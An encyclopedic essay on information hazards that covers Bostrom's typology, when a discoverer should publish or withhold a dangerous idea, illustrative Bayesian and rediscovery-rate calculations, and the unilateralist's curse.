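# Information hazards: when to hold back a new idea that seems dangerous

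## What an information hazard is, and what a discoverer has to decide

An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm, either directly or by helping someone do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Information Hazards* (2011), which also describes about thirty kinds. Researchers in biosecurity and artificial intelligence have since adopted the term.

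The concept matters most to someone who believes they have found a new, powerful and dangerous idea. They can publish it, tell a few people, or say nothing. Publishing informs both the people who could build defenses and the people who could misuse the idea, and it cannot be undone. Telling a few people may bring advice and early countermeasures, but each of them may pass the idea on. Saying nothing leaves defenders unaware of the idea, and it stays secret only until someone else discovers it.

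In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom illustrates how hard the choice could become with an invented history. The physicist Leo Szilard realizes in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary household materials, and he wants other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. He will persuade few of them without giving his reason, but explaining it would spread the knowledge he hopes to contain. Bostrom thinks Szilard will fail either way, because physics will soon advance far enough for any inventive student to have the same insight.

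In practice, discoverers often choose something between full publication and full secrecy. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two rival AI companies, disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. They had informed the US government, and they are withholding their methods.

### The definition and its limits

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or helps someone to cause it. A false idea therefore does not count, however frightening it seems to the person who holds it. Plans for a weapon that would not work, for example, are not an information hazard, even though they may waste a reader's time or cause an accident. Bostrom excluded false information because the ways it hurts people are mostly obvious, as when a patient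 takes a carcinogenic drug in the mistaken belief that it is safe.

One complication is that a true statement can contain a false one. In Bostrom's example, Bob takes a scripture literally and obeys whatever it commands, but he hasn't yet read the line that tells readers to drink sea water. The command is bad advice, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and telling Bob so could hurt him. Something similar can happen with a mistaken discovery. The claim that a method would kill many people may be false, but it can still be true that a serious expert fears the method, and an adversary might find that worth knowing.

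The definition also requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies catastrophic risks, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group suggests the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when someone thinks there might be harm but has no specific reason to expect it. Otherwise, all of biology could be called an information hazard. Bostrom makes two smaller exclusions. The first is harm caused by giving a command, as when a dictator orders an invasion. The second is harm that is right to inflict, as when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, although this is a hazard from the criminal's point of view.

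Outside the academic literature, many people use the short form "infohazard" only for knowledge that hurts the person who acquires it, such as a film spoiler. The online essay *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info* argues for keeping that narrow meaning and proposes "exfohazard" for ideas that endanger everyone else, though a commenter objected that the broad meaning came first. Scholars have adopted the broad meaning. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies it to pathogens, and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applies it to much more everyday leaks, including those of trade secrets and health diagnoses.

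### Six ways in which information travels

Bostrom classifies information hazards both by how the information is transferred and by the harm it does. He lists six modes of transfer, three of which matter a great deal to a discoverer.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon blueprint or the genome of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard can come from a general idea without such detail. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, since a competent team can work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, because once one country has exploded a bomb, every other country knows it can be done. Publishing a discovery without the details therefore reduces a data hazard but may do very little about an idea hazard.

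An attention hazard arises when someone points to an idea or data that is already available but little noticed. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm, most of them poor, so a person who singles out the potent ones saves the adversary much of the work. A careful public study of a country's worst vulnerabilities can therefore serve as a list of targets, even if it was meant for defensive planning. Lewis and colleagues cite a case in which American officials' worry about bioterrorism seems to have prompted Al-Qaeda to begin a bioterror program. Attempts at suppression can draw attention too. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, it became a bestseller. Discussing an idea can thus add risk even when the idea is already public, and so can conspicuously refusing to discuss it.

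The remaining modes are easier to overlook. A template hazard comes from an example that people copy, often without noticing, as when a child picks up the habits of a delinquent friend. A signaling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person who does it. Able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves, so important work goes undone. Someone who says they have a dangerous idea risks the same embarrassment. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid account of an event can trigger a state of mind that a dry report of the same facts would not.

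### The harms that bear on a new and powerful idea

Bostrom's other classification sorts information hazards by their effects. Its examples range from nuclear war to a relative giving away a soccer result, and much of the classification has little to do with discoveries.

| Group | Types of hazard | An example from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Enemy, competitiveness, intellectual property, commitment, knowing-too-much | A burglar learns when the owner will return home |
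| Social organization and markets | Norm, information asymmetry, unveiling, recognition | Sellers of used cars know more than buyers, so good cars leave the market |
| Irrationality and error | Ideological, distraction and temptation, role model, biasing, de-biasing, neuropsychological, information-burying | Lawyers hide a damaging document in a mass of paper |
| Valuable states and activities | Psychological reaction (disappointment, spoiler, mindset), belief-constituted value, embarrassment | A dying mother learns that her son has been killed |
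| Information technology systems | Infrastructure failure, infrastructure misuse, artificial intelligence | A state database works as designed and helps a later regime find its opponents |
| Development | Development | Advances in physics make nuclear weapons possible |

The most familiar type of information hazard for a discoverer is enemy hazard, in which an opponent obtains information and becomes more dangerous. Bostrom shows how one's own research can feed this threat. A country invents a weapon, the design leaks, and its soldiers face that weapon in the next war. Suppose a leading power can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its rival's level. Inventing faster will then not widen its lead, but will bring both sides more destructive weapons sooner. And if weapons eventually reach a point where no one can improve them much, the rival will catch up. Bostrom concludes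 that such a power might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. His argument is relevant to a discoverer who plans to share an idea only with a friendly government.

A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival learns something that weakens one's own position, even if the rival means no harm. A job applicant, for example, can lose out because another applicant knows more. Firms protect their methods with patents, non-disclosure agreements and physical security for this reason. A company with a dangerous idea can therefore have two motives for keeping quiet, protecting the public and protecting its business, and outsiders will struggle to tell them apart.

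A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new capabilities, some of which do harm through accidents or through misuse by a wide range of people. It does not depend on an existing rivalry. Bostrom's leading example is the physics behind the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. He also includes innocent advances, such as medicine that saves infants but can contribute to overpopulation. A dangerous capability usually draws on several fields. Someone developing a biological weapon would use virology, genetics, biochemistry and ordinary medicine, so a single discoverer will often have only part of the knowledge needed. Bostrom admits that the line between development and enemy hazards is vague, and one technology can pose both.

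A knowing-too-much hazard is a danger to the person who has the information. When Stalin's wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, killed herself in 1932, Soviet officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate, and a court later sentenced them to death in a trial supposedly about something else. Few discoverers face anything so extreme, but a person who confides a valuable secret to a friend also exposes the friend to whatever danger comes with knowing it.

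Norm hazard, which is less intuitive, arises where a useful social arrangement exists only because people expect one another to keep to it. Honesty benefits people when most others are honest but makes them victims in a corrupt society, so true news about how others behave can push a society from the better state into the worse. Bostrom illustrates a related effect with drivers on their way to a music festival who reach a junction with ruined signs. Each has a vague memory of the way that is right two times in three. The first two turn right. The third remembers that the way is left but trusts their two memories over his own, so he follows them, as does everyone behind him. The first two have a one in nine chance of both being wrong, in which case the whole crowd gets lost. If thick fog had hidden the other cars, each driver would have relied on memory alone, and about two thirds would have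 arrived. Seeing what others did gave the drivers true information but made the group as a whole less reliable.

### What Bostrom lists as responses

Bostrom says plainly that his aim is to catalogue the ways these harms can happen, not to estimate how common or serious they are or to weigh them against the benefits of information. This restraint is proper, but readers can easily forget it. A list of thirty hazards makes knowledge look dangerous, much as a list of thirty side effects does for a medicine, and neither list includes the frequencies needed to make a decision.

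In many cases, he writes, the best response is no response. The benefits of information may exceed its harms by so much that society still invests too little in finding and spreading it, even after allowing for every hazard. People can also tolerate a risk or insure against it. Where more is necessary, there are alternatives to censorship, such as investing less in the search so that the hazardous knowledge arrives later or not at all. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency made such a request, asking both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing, on the grounds that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

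Another option is to disclose more, which can remove dangers that come from partial knowledge, as when one party to a bargain knows something that the other does not. Changing the format or context of the information may help with other dangers. Policy can also prevent the harm without restricting the knowledge. For example, genetic tests threaten a private health insurance market much more than they threaten a publicly funded system that covers everyone.

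Bostrom says little about the options between full publication and silence, but Convergence Analysis's guide for researchers, also titled *Information hazards*, describes several. A discoverer might publish only the part that does more good than harm, after checking that readers could not reconstruct the rest. They might tell only the people who can judge the danger or build a defense, or stay quiet and watch whether anyone else is getting close to the idea. A comment beneath the guide quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who advises anyone with a potentially dangerous idea to consult three trusted people first and then widen the circle gradually, as engineers release a new software feature to a few users before the rest. Critch would apply this even to an idea with only a 1 percent chance of posing an extinction threat, because many people have such ideas. If a hundred of them each release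 one, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one poses such a threat is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This result depends on the 1 percent being a fair estimate, and people who have just had an alarming idea may not be able to judge it well.

### Two policies, and a warning about secrecy

Bostrom ends with two contrasting policies and does not choose between them. Under the first, universities and learned societies would give up their unconditional commitment to pursuing truth and ask which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to obstruct. Outsiders would take part in these decisions because scholars tend to think well of their own fields. Supporters of the second policy can accept that true information is sometimes harmful and still hold that people are better off, on balance, with free inquiry. Bostrom observes that the best argument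 for this uncompromising position may itself rest on a type of information hazard, a norm hazard, because norms of truth-seeking are valuable and fragile, and each convenient exception weakens them.

He also relays a warning from Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, about the people who decide what stays secret. Kantrowitz wrote that these insiders come from a culture in which "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status." Much of their power comes from knowing what others do not, so they unsurprisingly regard publication as dangerous. Kantrowitz acknowledged that academic researchers, himself included, have the opposite bias, because they are rewarded for publishing and therefore favor openness.

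The remark about status rests on an argument about error. Kantrowitz separated ordinary mistakes, which anyone can correct without embarrassing the powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people have reasons to protect. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the outcome depends on political strength, so bad decisions survive. He accepted that secrecy can work briefly in an emergency, before the habit of abusing it spreads, and that some secrets, such as the positions of submarines, are justified.

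The argument is plausible, but Kantrowitz offered little evidence for it. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a sympathetic later assessment, notes that his essay contains few examples or sources, and that private companies routinely develop products in secret without obvious ruin. A commenter there added that agencies and defense contractors have worked in secret for decades, and that a quick comparison of their work in the 1950s and the 1980s does not suggest a dramatic decline. The commenter and the assessment's writer agreed that the main uncertainty is whether the harm from secrecy stays roughly constant, which might be acceptable, or keeps growing.

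Kantrowitz's worry about motives survives these objections better than his prediction of decay, and it carries over to private individuals. A lone discoverer has no security clearance to display, but believing that one holds a world-changing secret is flattering, and keeping the secret protects the belief from criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses the institutional form of the problem, warning that an exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity." The proposed remedy is a signed statement for every restriction, which must cover five points:

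- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how large the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would be enough
- what level of disclosure applies
- when someone will reconsider the decision

A restriction that lacks any of the five parts should not go through. Someone acting alone could fill in the same form, but the part they are most likely to leave out is probably the date for reconsideration.

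### Four questions for the discoverer

Whether to speak in a particular case depends on four things that no typology can supply:

1. Is the idea true?
2. Is it powerful?
3. Would others lack it without the discoverer?
4. Does silence prevent more harm than it causes?

A discoverer first has to decide whether the idea is true, for two reasons. A false idea can't be an information hazard, and an idea kept secret is harder to check because nobody else can look for mistakes.

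An idea's power depends on how much it adds to the ability to cause harm. Lewis and colleagues propose that highly hazardous information must give someone a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. When a danger has several components, the hardest one to discover carries most of the hazard, and each component matters less while many of the others remain unknown. The guide *Information hazards* uses "potency" for a similar quality, which depends on how many people the information could affect, how badly and for how long.

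The same guide uses "counterfactual rarity" to mean how few people already have the information or will soon reach it anyway. This depends on how much specialized knowledge the idea requires, how counterintuitive it is and what rewards there are for finding it. Lewis and colleagues argue that the likely adversaries matter too. If they are few and sophisticated, an easily found idea can circulate widely, since they probably have it already and defenders stand to gain. But publishing even an easy idea to numerous, unskilled adversaries may help many of them past a step they would not have managed alone.

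Silence can prevent harm only if the idea is true, powerful and rare. Suppose a discoverer gives the idea an even chance of being true, an even chance of being powerful if it is true, and an even chance of being rare if it is both. The chance of all three is then one in eight. That may still justify caution when the possible harm is catastrophic, and Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for care, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. The discoverer must also consider the defenses that no one builds and the errors that no one corrects while the idea stays private. Silence also helps only until someone else publishes the idea. If another group would do so in six months, the benefit of the delay depends largely on whether anyone who knows of the danger uses that time to prepare.

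## Formal argument: what it shows that no one else seems to be working on an idea

A discoverer can get from an unfamiliar idea to a heavy responsibility in four steps:

1. I have this idea.
2. I see no one pursuing it.
3. So no one has exploited it.
4. So whether it spreads depends on me.

The conclusions can be false even if the first two statements are true, because the discoverer sees only part of other people's work. Researchers rarely publish failures, companies and governments keep some projects private, and specialists in another field may use words the discoverer would never think to search for. The last step is also weak because even if nobody else has the idea today, somebody may think of it next year, whatever the discoverer does.

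Other people draw the opposite conclusion from the same silence and assume that an idea nobody pursues must be bad. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "Chesterton's Absence of a Fence." G. K. Chesterton advised people not to remove a fence until they knew why someone had put it up. In Yudkowsky's inversion, a person decides against building a fence because, if one were useful there, someone would already have built it. Silence is usually weak evidence for either conclusion, because several quite different situations produce it.

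### Five explanations for the silence

At least five situations would leave a discoverer seeing no one at work on an idea:

- The idea works and is new.
- Others tried it, it failed, and they did not publish the failure.
- People already know it under another name.
- Others hold it privately or are working on it now.
- Nobody has tried it, and it does not work.

The idea's spread depends on the discoverer only if it works and is new. If others tried it and failed, there is nothing dangerous to hold back, and the discoverer may spend years keeping a mistake secret. An untried idea that does not work is just as harmless, but only a test can show the discoverer that it doesn't work. Publishing something that people already know under another name creates at most an attention hazard. If others hold the idea privately, they partly control its spread, and since some of them may be hostile, defenders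 may need a warning soon.

### What a fruitless search is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how much a fruitless search should change the discoverer's mind. The revised probability of each explanation is its starting probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is correct, divided by the sum of these products for all five explanations. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

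| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance that a quick search finds nothing | Probability after the quick search | Probability after a thorough search and a passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is new | 2% | 0.95 | 2.5% | 25.1% |
| Tried and failed | 60% | 0.90 | 71.4% | 39.7% |
| Known under another name | 25% | 0.30 | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Held by others | 2% | 0.90 | 2.4% | 23.8% |
| Untried and does not work | 11% | 0.95 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

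For an idea that works and is new, the product is 0.02 × 0.95, or 0.019. Dividing this by the sum of the five products, 0.7565, gives about 2.5 percent, so the search raises the probability of the discoverer's favorite explanation by only about half a percentage point. The increase is small because a search is almost as likely to find nothing when others have failed without publishing as when the idea is new. The search mainly lowers the probability that people know the idea under another name, and most of that probability shifts to unpublished failure.

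Now suppose the discoverer searches thoroughly, so that the chance of missing an idea known under another name falls from 0.3 to 0.02. The search alone raises the probability that the idea works and is new to only 2.8 percent. A test can raise it much more. Assume that a working idea passes with a chance of 0.9 and a failed or unworkable one with a chance of 0.05. An idea known under another name passes with a chance of 0.5, since it may be a known success or a known failure. A pass then raises the probability that the idea works and is new to about 25 percent.

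Passing the test raises the probability that the idea works and others already have it to about 24 percent. The probability that it works and no one else has it is almost the same. Both started at 2 percent, and they have stayed almost equal because a search cannot find a private project and a working idea is just as likely to pass the test whether or not a rival has it. The discoverer has therefore learned a good deal about whether the idea works but almost nothing about whether others have it. Even after the test, the chance that the idea does not work is nearly one in two.

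These results depend heavily on the starting figures and on the quality of the test:

| What changes | Works and is new, after the quick search | Works and is new, after the thorough search and the test | Held by others, after the thorough search and the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 25% | 24% |
| New, working ideas are rarer: 0.2% at the start, with 61.8% for tried and failed | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
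| Few people have looked: 10% for works and is new, 30% for tried and failed, 33% for untried and does not work | 12% | 64% | 12% |
| Rivals are common: 10% for held by others, 3% for untried and does not work | 2.5% | 13% | 63% |
| The test is lax, and bad ideas pass 30% of the time | 2.5% | 7% | 7% |

A test that the discoverer designs, runs and judges alone may be closer to the lax one. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky gives a rough basis for the starting figure of 2 percent. He estimates that a realistic person will substantially improve on their civilization's knowledge between zero and two times in a lifetime, and only after years of work. He adds that a few people can count up to ten successes, and that anyone who counts more is a crackpot. If someone has a hundred ideas in a lifetime that feel this important, then at most about two of them are that important.

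How someone arrived at the idea also matters. Yudkowsky compares the search for a real opening to the work of computer security professionals, who scan a large system for the rare weak lines rather than picking twenty lines of code and resolving to break them. An idea that survived years of comparing candidates therefore deserves a higher starting probability than someone's first thought. If an outsider reached an idea in a day, it is probably obvious to people with years of training.

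### When a gap is believable

Choosing a realistic starting figure means judging how many capable people have looked and what they stood to gain. Economists have a joke about this, which *If it were a real $20 bill* (Popik) traces to at least 1984. One economist notices a $20 bill on the sidewalk, and another replies that it can't be real because someone would have picked it up already.

The second economist has a point in some settings. Slate Star Codex's *Money On The Ground* (2014) argues that a bill someone has just dropped is believable, but one that has been lying in Times Square all week is more likely to be a picture painted on the sidewalk. Yudkowsky's opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, moves the bill to Grand Central Station and adds a small survey: of twenty young people he asked, five had found a $20 bill on the street, and only one had done so twice. Marginal Revolution's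 *Daniel Gross, Me, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2010) tells two true stories. Gross, a journalist, picked up a real £10 note at Davos among chief executives and Nobel Prize-winning economists, while the blogger bent down near Wall Street for what turned out to be an advertisement folded to look like money.

Comparing ideas to banknotes makes ideas look better than they are, however. A reader of Yudkowsky's chapter observes that the chance of a bill being fake depends on how many fake and real bills are lying about, and that a much larger share of ideas are failures. Picking up a bill also takes almost no effort. A commenter at Slate Star Codex asks how long a bill would lie on the floor of a clinic for back injuries, where bending down is hard. Similarly, an idea that needs expensive equipment or rare skills can go unused for years even though many people know of it.

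Yudkowsky thinks silence about an idea is most informative where many skilled people compete for the same reward and any of them can act on what they find. His example is the short-term price of heavily traded stocks. Firms hire physicists to look for pricing errors, and whoever finds one profits from it and corrects it. An amateur who thinks they have found a simple way to beat that market is almost certainly mistaken. Silence is less informative when nobody would gain by acting. Yudkowsky describes a simplified version of academic research in which a project goes ahead only if it offers the researcher enough citations and the funder enough prestige. A valuable project that offers neither can be obvious and still not get done, because even a public-spirited researcher would need a funder.

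His two main examples are weaker than they appear. In one, he believed Japan's central bank was creating too little money. No outsider could profit by correcting the policy, and the bank's governors earned no bonus for getting it right, so he was not surprised that an error had lasted. He reported that when the bank changed course in 2013, the economy grew by 2.3 percent after a falling trend. Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), checked the official data and found no falling trend apart from the global recession, and no clear change in the trend after 2013. Barnett does not think the new policy was wrong, but his findings mean the case no longer shows an amateur outdoing the experts.

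The other example is medical. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that sunlight in Chile relieved but a standard lightbox did not. He searched online for trials of much brighter light, found none, and put up 130 LED bulbs for about $600. Her symptoms mostly went away the first winter and partly the second. A reader later pointed out that someone else had already tried this and written about it online. Another reader recalled proposing very bright lights on the same forum five years earlier, in a discussion where Yudkowsky had commented. The treatment seems to have helped, and the medical system may well have neglected it, but the idea was not new, and his fairly careful search had missed that.

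But some gaps are real. Another of his readers, who researched treatments for a company called MetaMed, describes a therapy that partly helped patients and seemed to help more at higher doses. The reader could find no evidence that anyone had tried enough of it to bring patients to normal levels. A Slate Star Codex commenter thought in sixth grade of using electric charge to create sensations of touch, and assumed engineers were already working on it. Almost nobody was, although the necessary parts had been on sale for decades. If everyone reasoned like the second economist, no one would pick up a real banknote. Econlib's *quantum finance* (2014) similarly argues that markets are efficient only because traders believe they are not and keep looking for information. The economist John Kay agrees that a banknote on the pavement is probably litter, but thinks a few skilled searchers can still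 find enough to make searching worthwhile.

So an idea is most likely to have gone unexploited in a small field, between two disciplines, or where few people have a motive to look. Dangerous ideas sometimes fit the last description, because most scientists do not look for ways to cause mass harm, and those who stumble on one have little to gain by pursuing it. But military and intelligence agencies do have a motive, and they seldom publish, so a lack of open work on a weapon could mean either that no one is working on it or that the work is secret. Finding an incentive that might have kept people away is also not enough to show that an idea has been neglected. Yudkowsky warns that a careless thinker will find such an incentive in every field, whether or not the field has neglected anything.

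### How long silence lasts

How long silence can delay the spread of a new, working idea depends on the rediscovery rate, p, the chance that someone else finds the idea in a given year. If p is constant, the chance that no one has found it after t years is (1 − p)ᵗ, and the expected wait is about 1/p years, or about ten years at 10 percent and two at 50 percent. A few very long waits pull the average up. At 10 percent, someone is slightly more likely than not to find the idea within seven years. Researchers have measured rediscovery rates for some kinds of finding, but the holder of a new idea has to guess its rate.

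The wait until someone else finds the idea equals the delay gained by staying silent only if that person makes it public. If each later discoverer has an even chance of keeping quiet, the expected delay roughly doubles. If the next discoverer is an attacker who uses the idea secretly, harm begins before the defenders know about it.

A discoverer who stays quiet and watches can learn a little about p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 3 percent or 30 percent a year. After five years in which no one else has found the idea, the probability that p is 3 percent rises from 50 to about 84 percent. But this works only if the discoverer would notice a rediscovery, which they would not if everyone in the field hid their dangerous findings.

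A longer delay makes the decision to stay silent matter more, but whether silence helps or hurts depends on the balance of harm and benefit. Suppose that once the idea is public it does harm worth H and good worth B each year, and that silence postpones both by D years. Silence then gains D × (H − B). With a yearly harm of 5 and a benefit of 3, a ten-year delay gains 20 and a two-year delay gains 4. If the benefit is 7, the same delays lose 20 and 4. The claim that someone else will find the idea soon is therefore a reason to think the decision matters less, but not a reason to publish.

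Defenders can change the result by preparing before the idea spreads. Suppose the idea endangers people from the day it becomes public until defenders finish a countermeasure, which takes two years from the day they learn of the idea. Publishing now brings two years of danger, starting today. If the discoverer tells no one and the idea comes out in ten years, the two years of danger start then, unless something else has improved by that time. If the discoverer privately warns the defenders now, they can finish long before the idea comes out, and the danger never begins. If someone else is going to publish in six months, the private warning shortens the danger from two years to eighteen months.

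Some dangers have no such countermeasure. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares fields on this point. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, which is a large part of the case for disclosing flaws. For some viruses, every attempt to develop a vaccine has failed. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a larger potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure, whether good or bad, so knowing that a harm would be catastrophic does not settle whether to disclose the idea.

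Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common use of the delay argument, in which researchers sometimes justify publishing because another group will soon publish the same result anyway. They would have researchers ignore this and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten groups could each publish because they correctly expected the other nine to do so. They still count the chance that attackers will discover the idea independently, as does *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which applies their framework to the release of AI models. Their rule makes sense for colleagues who can expect to follow a common norm. It is less useful when a rival is unknown or hostile, because researchers then need an honest estimate of the delay to decide how urgently to warn defenders.

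### Why important ideas rarely stay rare

The rediscovery rate rises with the number of people searching. If one rival has a 2 percent chance of finding the idea each year, the expected wait is fifty years. With twenty such rivals working independently, the combined chance is about 33 percent a year and the expected wait is about three years. The obvious power that alarms an idea's discoverer also attracts rivals, so other people are probably close behind, and silence tends to achieve least for the most alarming ideas.

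Keeping an idea secret can signal that it is worth pursuing. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, and that partial publication therefore achieved little.

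In the online discussion *The problem with infohazards as a concept* (2023), one participant contrasts two discoveries made at Bell Labs. The inventors of the transistor knew that other laboratories, including one at Purdue University, were working on semiconductors, and they worried about losing the patent. If they had kept quiet, the world would probably have had the transistor soon anyway. Claude Shannon's theory of information seems different, because most engineers had assumed that different kinds of information needed different equipment and so did not see a problem to solve. Shannon showed that every communication channel has a single capacity, measured in bits, and can carry any kind of message almost without error if the message's information content stays below that capacity.

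Another participant doubts that Shannon was so far ahead. Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928, when Shannon was twelve. Shannon was also among the first people to work with both early computers and encrypted messages, in which a single wrong character can make the whole text unreadable, and others would soon have met the same problem. The first participant replies that Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, devised the first efficient error-correcting code. That suggests Shannon's influence, but it also fits the view that new machines had created a need for error correction, and there is no way to test which explanation is right.

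If Shannon's case is the exception it appears to be, silence delays an idea longest when the idea answers a question nobody has thought to ask. Few such ideas look dangerous in advance. A discoverer who expects a long delay usually has to believe both that the idea is obviously powerful enough to justify alarm and that other capable people have failed to notice it. Both can be true of an idea that is hard to think of but easy to recognize once someone states it, and the case for silence is strongest for such ideas.

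### Who is speaking, and who listens

Even a new and powerful idea has no effect until someone capable uses it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication most helps people of middling ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, wants strong evidence that an AI idea works before anyone calls it hazardous. In response, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that much depends on the speaker, and he would first ask what exactly that person plans to say, to whom, and in what context.

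Byrnes thinks that if AI needs a fundamentally new approach before it can transform the world, somebody has probably already proposed it and been ignored because the approach had not yet worked well, seemed implausible or was hard to follow. If an unknown person says that this approach is the right one, they add one more guess to many. The same claim could have a real effect if it came from a leader of the field in a keynote speech, someone who controls research funding, or a programmer who publishes working code. A discoverer without an audience may therefore be less dangerous than they fear, though they will also have trouble warning anyone. This is less reassuring when strangers can easily test the idea, since a successful test can persuade people without a famous advocate.

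Byrnes disagrees with Millidge about the evidence. He argues that in a world with advanced airplanes but no rockets, the first rockets would perform far worse than airplanes, and for years they wouldn't fly at all because nobody had invented the fuel. An important idea can therefore fail every early test because other parts it needs don't exist yet. The 0.9 chance of passing in the worked example is for an idea that people can test on its own. If they can't, failing a test is weaker evidence against the idea.

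Byrnes would also ask whether other researchers are likely to find and publish the idea before it matters. If so, the discoverer might put it aside and work on something else. Little is lost by this if the idea turns out to be wrong, but the delay does more harm when defenders need years to prepare, because the discoverer may be the only friendly person who could give them an early start.

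## Formal argument: why several well-meaning holders of an idea release it too often

Several people often hold the same dangerous idea, either because a team shares a result or because laboratories with no contact reach it in the same year, and any of them can publish it without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a group will release harmful ideas too often, even if every member is unselfish and usually judges well. This problem, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse, arises because the person with the most favorable view of releasing the idea decides for everyone.

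*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) describes a hypothetical team of vaccine researchers who accidentally make a virus more contagious. Publishing the result might help people build defenses or help someone build a weapon. Most of the team think publishing is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. Lewis, in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), asks whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox was a real case of this kind. The clearest historical example in *The Unilateralist's Curse* is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done in the nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

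### The model and its arithmetic

In the model, each of N people can release the idea without the others' agreement, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Releasing the idea has a true value, which is negative if release would do more harm than good. Each person's estimate of this value equals the true value plus a random error that is independent of everyone else's, and a person releases the idea if their estimate is above zero.

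Suppose N people hold a harmful idea, and each independently has a chance p of misjudging it as worth releasing. The chance that nobody makes this mistake is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 10 percent, a single holder releases the idea 10 percent of the time. With five holders the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and with ten it is 65 percent. The chance rises because more people could make the mistake, even though each of them judges no worse than the single holder.

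If five people each misjudge one idea in ten, independently of one another, all five will misjudge a good idea and keep it secret only once in 100,000 times. A harmful idea gets out if any one of them misjudges it. Nearly all the group's mistakes are therefore releases of harmful ideas, although each member is as likely to be too cautious as too bold. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item is worth. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to move further above the truth, even though its average estimate tends to become more accurate.

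The curse is strongest for ideas whose harm is small compared with the errors people make in judging it. If the errors follow a bell curve, each holder has a 10 percent chance of misjudging an idea whose harm is about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the errors. If the harm equals the standard deviation, the chance that at least one of four holders releases the idea is about half. If the harm is three times the standard deviation, the chance is only about 1 percent even with ten holders. That low figure may not apply to unprecedented dangers, because nobody has much practice at judging them and the errors may be very large.

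The calculation assumes that the holders' errors are independent. Ten people with the same training may share a blind spot and all be wrong together, in which case the chance of release is closer to 10 percent than to 65. Other features of real groups make the problem worse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, points out that people tend to overrate their own ideas. It adds that holders with less reliable judgment will act alone more often, and may also carry out the plan badly.

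The unilateralist's curse is milder when a mistaken act can be undone, but publication usually can't be. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a commentary on dangerous biology, warns that a single well-meaning scientist can permanently release a hazard.

### When one person can block an idea

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one member of a group can stop something, since the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone. Suppose five coauthors must all consent before a paper appears, and the paper would do more good than harm. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 percent.

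The unilateralist's curse also covers cases where one member of a group can block what the others want, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. In their example from Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. In another example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support. Some vetoes serve a country's own interests, but others may reflect an honest disagreement about the common good. People who hold a veto, like people who can act alone, should therefore be slower to use that power than their own opinion suggests.

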